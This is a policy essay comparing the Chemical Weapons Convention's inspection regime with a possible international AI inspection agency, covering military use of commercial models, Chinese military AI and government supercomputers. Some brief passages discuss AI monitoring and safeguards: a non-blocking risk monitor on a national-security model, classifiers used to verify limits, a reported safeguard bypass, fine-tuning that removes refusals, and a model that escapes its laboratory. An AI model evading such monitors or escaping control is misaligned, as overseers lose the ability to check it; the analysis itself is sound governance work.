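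The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the convention's 193 members comply. Its designers modeled it on the IAEA but gave OPCW inspectors access to military sites. No other treaty offers better evidence that an AI agency could inspect military programs in many countries at once.

### From declaration to destruction

Under the rules in OPCW's *Declarations*, a state that joined the convention with chemical weapons first had to give the coordinates of every store, a diagram of the bunkers, and an inventory of the munitions by type, calibre, number and chemical fill. From then on, it could move the weapons out only to destroy them. Inspectors came promptly to check the inventory. They counted the munitions, fitted seals that would reveal any removal, and could tag individual shells for later sampling.

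Instruments then monitored each store. Inspectors also returned at times the state could not predict, with 48 hours' notice and a right of "unimpeded access" to every part of the site. Once a destruction plant was ready, the state had to notify inspectors at least four hours before each shipment left the store. They checked the shipment on arrival and could stay at the plant for as long as destruction continued, where they could watch the process, examine what came out of it and see the metal casings wrecked. After each period of work, the OPCW confirmed how much the state had destroyed.

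Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all but 1,811 tonnes of it in the most dangerous category. The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 plants to verify that the agents were destroyed, according to NACWC's *Destruction*. The inspectors spent 236,150 working days on site, an average of just over three days per tonne.

Fourteen states also declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons. Article V required each state to close its factories within 90 days of joining and let inspectors confirm that they stayed closed (Lewik). By the end of 2018, the states had destroyed 74 factories and converted the other 23 to peaceful use (United Nations). The destruction of declared chemical weapons ended on 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky (OPCW 2023).

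The convention gave members ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons and allowed extensions to a maximum of fifteen, until April 2012. The United States missed that limit by eleven years, largely because safe destruction proved harder and more expensive than expected. But inspectors could see how much remained, so other members had less reason to suspect that the delay was a trick.

An AI agency could copy some of this. Its inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre, seal them and watch them being shredded. Watching someone delete a model would prove very little, because a copy might exist elsewhere. The convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" process, and for AI only destroying the hardware fits that definition.

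### A military allowance with a ceiling

The ban still leaves room for some military work. Armed forces need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, so the convention permits research for protection. The rules for the most dangerous chemicals, which the treaty lists in Schedule 1, are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*:

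- A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year.
- It must make them at a single small facility, apart from minor exceptions. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the larger vessels may hold no more than 500 litres between them.
- One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
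- The state must declare both sites, report each year what they made and what they expect to make, and accept inspections and monitoring instruments.

A tonne of nerve agent could kill many people, but an army would need far more for a war. The eight states with stockpiles declared an average of about 9,000 tonnes each.

Unlike the military exemptions in AI law, this allowance subjects military work to closer scrutiny than civilian work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medicine or research need not declare its production, but one that makes the same amount for military protection must.

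The limit on vessels is also clever, because measuring a tank is much easier than reconstructing everything once made in it. An AI charter could similarly allow each state one declared military cluster with a fixed number of chips. But chemical defence needs only small amounts of the chemical, such as a few grams of sarin to test a gas mask, whereas a ministry might insist that it cannot test its networks properly without a model as capable as the enemy's. A chip limit high enough to allow such a model would also allow a weapon.

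### How a challenge inspection would work

Routine inspections cover what a state has declared. To find hidden weapons, the convention relies on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, including an undeclared military base. Any member can request one under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The member sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 elected states, and must identify the site and give the evidence for its suspicion.

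The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Three-quarters of all members, or 31, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A great power that wanted to keep inspectors out would therefore have to persuade 31 other governments in that time. The MIRI draft treaty on AI, by contrast, would give the United States and China a veto.

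The inspectors may not be nationals of either state. Once they reach the country, they work to the deadlines in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
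| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state lets the team inside |
| After 84 hours of inspection | The team stops, unless the state agrees to more time |

The accuser draws the perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused state may propose a different one if it contains all of the original. If the two sides cannot agree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's version becomes final, but the state must still give access to the area inside the original line. A state that used every deadline could therefore keep inspectors outside for four and a half days. In the meantime, the inspectors could photograph vehicles leaving the site, inspect some of them, and take air and soil samples around the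 edge.

Inside, the team works under managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is lawful. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a breach. The final report goes to every member and describes how well the state cooperated.

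Some of these rules would work badly at a data centre, where logging off the computers might hide what the inspectors had come to see. Inspectors also may not search people leaving the site. That hardly matters for artillery shells, but an engineer could leave with a trained model in a pocket. Four and a half days would also be long enough to erase the records of a training run, while nerve agents are harder to remove. Samples that inspectors took in Syria in November 2025 still contained signs of them, almost a year after the fall of the government that ran the weapons program, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

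### The inspection that nobody has requested

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years. The OPCW still prepares for one, and the Executive Council's business in July 2025 included a report on the staff's readiness (OPCW, 2025).

A request for a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* points out that it "insinuates suspicion". The accuser also has to hand over evidence, which might expose a spy or reveal that the accuser can read another state's messages. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused state had moved the weapons in time, that state could claim innocence and demand an inspection of the accuser in return. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked the OPCW to inspect it.

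Members also have gentler options. One state can ask another for an explanation, due within ten days, or have the Executive Council ask on its behalf. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with resolving a range of lapses through means such as informal clarification and technical help.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons about AI. It lists the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that played "crucial roles" in making such agreements effective. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that no state has requested one. The threat of an inspection did not deter Syria from cheating. It may have deterred some other governments, but nobody knows how many.

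New START gave each side a yearly quota of visits, so an inspection did not imply an accusation. An AI charter could do the same, or let the agency's own staff choose some undeclared sites to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff have to wait for a government to request such an inspection.

The 1998 U.S. law that carries out the convention also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. Without consent, officials must get a criminal search warrant from a judge before a challenge inspection can go ahead. Both provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

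The convention contains no such right. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a challenged state "cannot rightfully refuse an inspection", although it may limit what inspectors see. A President who used the clause to keep a challenge team out would break the treaty while acting within American law. If negotiators left a military exemption out of an AI treaty, a similar clause in an American law on AI inspections would restore it.

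### Syria's undeclared bombs

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors could check the declared sites, but they soon found gaps in the declaration. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 problems with it, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the program.

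In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, when Syria was already a member. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The inspectors could not search the country for whatever Syria had hidden. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. No government requested one, and the OPCW could not order one itself. In a March 2026 discussion of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, its director-general told the Executive Council that his staff had "no authority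 to act on its own initiative" in such situations.

Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities gave them more than 50,000 pages of documents in January 2026. Guldogan (2026) reported in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that May, which the UN's disarmament chief called a "momentous discovery". Syria then destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November, inspectors identified more equipment that was probably connected to the program, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

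Evidence disappeared even under Syria's new government. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Officials told them that the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

The undeclared bombs were presumably still in Syria in July 2023, when the OPCW announced that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The announcement was still accurate, because it covered only declared stockpiles. Similarly, an AI agency could accurately report that every declared chip was in its place even if a secret cluster was training a model.

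### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived. That summer a woman in nearby Amesbury died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same poison.

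Britain asked the OPCW for technical help rather than a challenge inspection. Its team took samples from the victims and the places involved. Independent laboratories confirmed the British finding that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The OPCW did not say who had made it or where. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and no state asked for an inspection of a Russian laboratory.

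The case showed a limit of counting stockpiles. An assassin needs so little nerve agent that even a perfect count of thousands of tonnes of declared weapons would not rule out a hidden supply. The OPCW could identify the chemical from samples but could not trace it to a laboratory that nobody had asked to search.

In 2019, members amended the convention's lists of chemicals for the first time. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), and the additions covered Novichoks. The following year, Germany asked the OPCW to test samples from Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader who had fallen ill on a flight. The laboratories found a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list.

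The convention covered it anyway, because the ban applies to any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people. The director-general repeated this in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The convention's lists determine which chemicals a state must declare, but the ban also covers poisons that nobody thought to list. An AI treaty based on a compute threshold would need a similar general clause, or a dangerous model that took less compute than expected would be legal.

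### Giving up a weapon that still matters

American inspectors and officers did not have to give up much for the convention to work. A US government editorial published by VOA in 2023 called the American stockpile "obsolete" and said that destroying it had taken more than thirty years, so the work must have begun before the convention took effect. The OPCW was inspecting depots that the army had already decided to empty, and inspectors were unlikely to learn anything there that would help an enemy in a war.

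Frontier AI is becoming more valuable to armed forces. President Trump's refusal to "open it up" while the United States is ahead would have made little sense for ageing nerve gas. Assad, who still had a use for chemical weapons, kept some and used them. Of the four states outside the convention, Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. All three have long faced hostile neighbours or rivals, which may give them more reason than most to keep the option of using chemical weapons.

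Biological weapons provide a closer comparison to AI, since dangerous research in both fields can look much the same as peaceful work. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and a large Soviet program went undetected under it. The United States had accepted inspectors in its chemical weapons depots, but in 2001, four years after the chemical convention took effect, it rejected a plan to add inspections of biological laboratories to the biological treaty. Wasil and colleagues cite the US ambassador's objection that a cheating state could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", and they also mention American concern about commercial secrets.

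Supporters of purpose-blind jurisdiction can reply that equal rules also made the chemical inspections easier to accept. An American officer who let inspectors into a depot knew that Russian depots were open on the same terms. No government had to accept a lower status, whereas states without nuclear weapons do under the NPT. This is plausible, but membership figures barely support it, because almost as many states have accepted nuclear safeguards on unequal terms. Equality may have mattered more to the great powers, which have opened their chemical depots but not their nuclear arsenals.

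Equal rules are also simpler under a total ban. When inspectors find an undeclared shell filled with sarin, they do not have to ask whether its owner has a good reason to keep it. No government proposes to give up AI altogether, so an agency would have to set a limit, and an equal limit would eliminate the leading country's advantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention would be a closer precedent if governments came to regard some kind of military AI as more dangerous to its owner than to the enemy, as they might with a model that kept escaping from its own laboratory.

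## Can military AI be separated from commercial AI?

Military AI is less separate from civilian industry than nerve gas, which armies kept in guarded depots. By 2026, the US armed forces were using general-purpose models from the companies that sell chatbots to the public, and Chinese forces had been trying out models that anyone can download. The reach of an agency that covers only civilian AI depends on how much of the AI used by armed forces comes from such models.

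### What the Pentagon has bought and what it uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had won its award a month before the others (Breaking Defense, 2025). The office said the companies would help the Pentagon use AI agents in a variety of missions (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). The contracts could total $800 million, but the Pentagon may spend less, and the awards show only that it intended to use the models.

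GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, is the department-wide platform for unclassified work. By September 2026 it included ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) spoke to two anonymous officials who used the platform. One had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The other could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's model, Claude. GenAI.mil was slower because it did not let users build agents or connect a model to their inboxes. Two users are a tiny sample, but their accounts suggest that access has spread faster than the most powerful uses.

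There is better evidence for classified networks, because Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) include these:

- Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.
- Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.
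- Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.
- By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

Some of this use was operational. Appeals judges wrote in an April order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). CNBC reported that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither account establishes what Claude did in any particular operation.

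After the two sides fell out, the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, including everything in the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his own policy, so his account of their satisfaction deserves some caution. But he confirmed that models from three commercial developers had worked inside an important military system.

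The replacement is also the best public evidence of how much the Pentagon depends on companies. When one of the world's richest militaries lost its supplier, it turned to that supplier's competitors. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, and he responded by buying several.

### The dispute over Claude

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

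On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts, which reached opposite results.

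| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might tamper with the product | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the label | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

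The Washington judges applied a broader law and held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Their ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

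On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

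The Washington ruling, if it stands, could cause trouble for an international agency. Suppose the agency's standard required companies to train their models to refuse to attack power grids. The Pentagon could argue that a company that complied had manipulated its product, and could exclude that company from defence work. The obvious solution for the company would be to make two versions, one that refuses and one that doesn't. Inspectors who tested the public version would then be testing a different model from the one the armed forces used.

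Anthropic's commercial and national-security versions of Claude already differ. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of its staff's requests until Anthropic changed the arrangements. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the national-security version, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

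### What OpenAI agreed to

On 28 February, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI and the Pentagon had apparently not yet signed a formal contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had rejected. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* makes this use subject to the law and to established safety and oversight protocols. But OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, which keeps them off devices such as drones, and it runs its own safety software around them, including classifiers, which are smaller programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify"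 that the Pentagon is respecting its limits.

The limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract cover mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the weapons limit as a ban on directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, which would let the Pentagon relax the limit by changing its policy. In July, OpenAI said its contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After early criticism, the company also changed the contract to require a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency.

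OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Neither is a neutral judge, since OpenAI was promoting its own contract and Amodei was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic.

The bigger difference for an inspector is how much each company knows about the Pentagon's use of its models. Anthropic hands over a finished model and can't see the Pentagon's prompts, nor can it change the model or switch it off once it is in use. An inspector at Anthropic could therefore learn how Claude was trained, but nothing about what officers ask it. OpenAI's safety software has to examine how the Pentagon uses its models, so some of OpenAI's cleared staff may hold records of that use. An agency would have more to find at OpenAI, which gives the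 Pentagon more reason to keep inspectors away.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government also restricts commercial models it has not bought. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export control powers and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass something in the models, presumably their safeguards.

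CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with new safeguards (McCann 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

This was a civilian product on general sale, yet officials treated it much like sensitive military equipment. An international agency's inspectors would mostly be foreign nationals. Under an order like this one, they could not have used Mythos 5, let alone examined its training, unless the government had made an exception. The order shows that Washington is willing to close a commercial model to foreigners within hours, but it is not evidence of a permanent policy, since foreigners soon regained access to the models.

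### What Chinese tenders and papers reveal

There is no comparable court record for China, so outsiders have to work from tenders, contract awards, patents and research papers. The main studies cover only 2023 to 2025.

The broadest study is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Most were newer firms that reported no state ownership, though state-owned defence groups remained leading suppliers. This is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from civilian companies. But the awards cover every kind of AI, and the PLA need not publish its secret contracts. Almost all the awards also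 predate January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that made it famous.

Reuters searched for particular models. In October 2025 it reported on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, including a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. A US official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry. The two counts cover different buyers, and the official did not publish the records. A tender is a request to buy, so it doesn't show that anyone delivered the product or used it. It may also require only that some other product work with DeepSeek.

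In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a model they had fine-tuned to answer military questions. They built it from Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets people download. According to Reuters, the team used a 13-billion-parameter version and about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on a model that people had already downloaded.

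No compute threshold would have caught this work. If each record contained 500 fragments of text, one pass through them would take:

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/2,500 of the level at which even the MIRI draft treaty would require approval. A single chip running at the practical speed used earlier could finish the computation in under three hours.

In the clearest report of actual use, the South China Morning Post said in March 2025 that a PLA hospital had approved a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to suggest treatments to its doctors. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training a version of Llama on a larger model's answers, so the hospital's software is probably derived from an American model. Public records contain nothing about China as strong as the American judges' statement that Claude was used in military operations, but this may be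 due as much to Chinese secrecy as to what the Chinese military actually does.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same facts

Supporters of a civilian-only agency can find this encouraging, because inspecting AI companies would already cover most of the training behind military AI. These inspections could also cover training behind foreign military systems. ChatBIT, a Chinese military system, was built on a Meta model, so inspecting Meta in California would have covered most of the computation behind it.

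Critics can use the same facts to predict that governments will resist inspections. A foreign inspector who found a way to mislead ChatGPT might also be able to mislead the officers who use it in Maven. Inspections threatened only commercial secrets before the companies became military suppliers, but now a defence ministry has a reason to object to every visit. Caroline Zier, who moved from the Pentagon to OpenAI, gave a mild version of this warning in November, when she urged American negotiators to weigh what they share with China against what they can expect in return.

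The critics' argument is weakest for models that anyone can download. China's armed forces can hardly claim that DeepSeek's published parameters are secret, since the Pentagon can study them. A government might still want to hide the training data, the methods or any private adaptations. The argument is much stronger for closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the June order suggests that the US government would make it.

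Knowing how much compute a training run used would do little to help an enemy fool the finished model, so a government could let inspectors check the amount at a company without revealing much of military value. Test results are more sensitive, because a list of the prompts that make a model misbehave would be useful to an enemy. Governments would be more likely to admit inspectors from an agency that began with compute and left the detailed tests to national authorities, though the agency would learn less about what the models can do.

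### What would decide between them

The supporters' conclusion fails if armed forces also train large models of their own. For any military model, the useful figure is the share of its training that took place where a civilian agency could look:

visible share = company's training ÷ (company's training + secret training)

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

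| What the military does | Secret training | Visible share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts the company's model to intercepted messages | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 99.9 per cent |
| Trains it further, with a tenth as much compute again | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 per cent |
| Doubles the training in secret | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 per cent |
| Trains an equally large model from the start | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

A high share would not make a model safe, since the last 0.1 per cent of training could remove its refusals. But if the share were high for every important military model in both countries, a civilian-only agency would have a fairly good view of military training.

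A good first step would be for Anthropic to publish how much compute it used to train Claude Gov. Judge Lin's order calls Claude Gov a set of "dedicated models", which could mean anything from a lightly adapted Claude to models with a long training run of their own. Anthropic knows which it is, and publishing the figure probably wouldn't reveal what the models do. The same figure for the versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the Pentagon uses would cover most of the known American cases.

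There is no mention in the court papers or published contracts of a frontier model that the Pentagon trained for itself, but a classified program would not appear in them. A government could clarify this by publishing two figures each year: the number of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP that its armed forces and intelligence services carried out or ordered, and the total compute those runs used. Neither the United States nor China publishes such figures. Until they do, the chips and electricity that governments control for themselves are the best clue to whether separate training on that scale is possible.

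## Could governments build frontier AI without the companies?

Even the US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, buys its supercomputers from firms such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), AMD and Nvidia. A government that wants frontier AI therefore needs hardware makers, but it might not need developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic if it could train a model with its own machines and staff.

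### Chips and power

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 machines, reports that companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share may be even lower, unless secret government machines make up the difference.

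The largest public machine that Pilz and colleagues found is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It cost $600 million and does classified work on the American nuclear stockpile, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). In March 2025 it had 22 per cent of the computing speed of xAI's Colossus, then the largest known company machine, which had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. The speed of the fastest company machines had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the fastest public ones by 1.9. If both trends continued, the fastest public machine would have about 11 per cent of the speed of the fastest company machine by March 2027.

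The gap in electricity is wider. El Capitan draws at most 34.8 megawatts, according to the reference page *El Capitan*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026, or about 30 times as much. Companies also run the next two sites on the list. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, an error much too small to close the gap.

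### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and put the Energy Department in charge. The challenges it takes on include designing weapons systems faster, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). By July 2026 the program had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a consortium of more than 340 members, 157 of them companies.

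Lux, the program's first supercomputer, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026. It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). AMD paid part of the cost and gets about half of the computing time (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*). Lux has a little over 4,000 chips, which together are about as fast as 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch notes reposted in *Largest AI Data Center*, so Lux has about one two-thousandth of the computing power sold by then.

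A larger machine is coming, but slowly. In late 2025 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, announced Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. It expected to receive Equinox in 2026, but in the middle of that year Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". In July the laboratory asked industry to help it build a computing centre with 100,000 chips. The first phase alone needs at least $6 billion of private investment, and Argonne wants to largely avoid using taxpayers' money, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Investors will expect computing time in return, so the government would find it hard to reserve the whole machine for a secret program.

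Solstice would also start behind the largest company site. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips would be about as fast as 230,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest company site had already reached 300,000 in June 2025. Solstice may be faster than that, since gentic.news reports that it will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

Two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory could matter more for military work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, plans to deploy Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). Bennet does not say how many AI chips they will have.

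### How long a training run would take

A simple formula shows what these machines could do:

days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is again taken as 40 per cent, which Pilz and colleagues also assume. A day has 86,400 seconds.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a 2025 estimate for one company's model, xAI's Grok 4. A Blackwell chip can theoretically perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need:

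(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 64 days

Pilz and colleagues' figures for El Capitan imply a peak of about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for the whole machine. OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates Lux, gives 2 × 10¹⁹ for Lux. The table also includes the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example.

| Machine | Peak operations a second | Trillion-parameter model (6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Grok 4 estimate (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
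|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Blackwell chips, as announced for Solstice | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 8 days | 64 days |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 39 days | 329 days |
| Lux | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 87 days | 723 days |

The table makes Lux look more powerful than it is relative to the other two systems, because its speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic used for the other figures. To use the machine's full capacity, the Energy Department would also need AMD's half of the computing time.

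The most important result for an international agency is that El Capitan, which the US government already owns and uses for secret work, is fast enough to train the trillion-parameter model in 39 days. The machine would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft treaty in about 16 hours. Any treaty with a limit near that level would have to deal with existing government machines from its first day.

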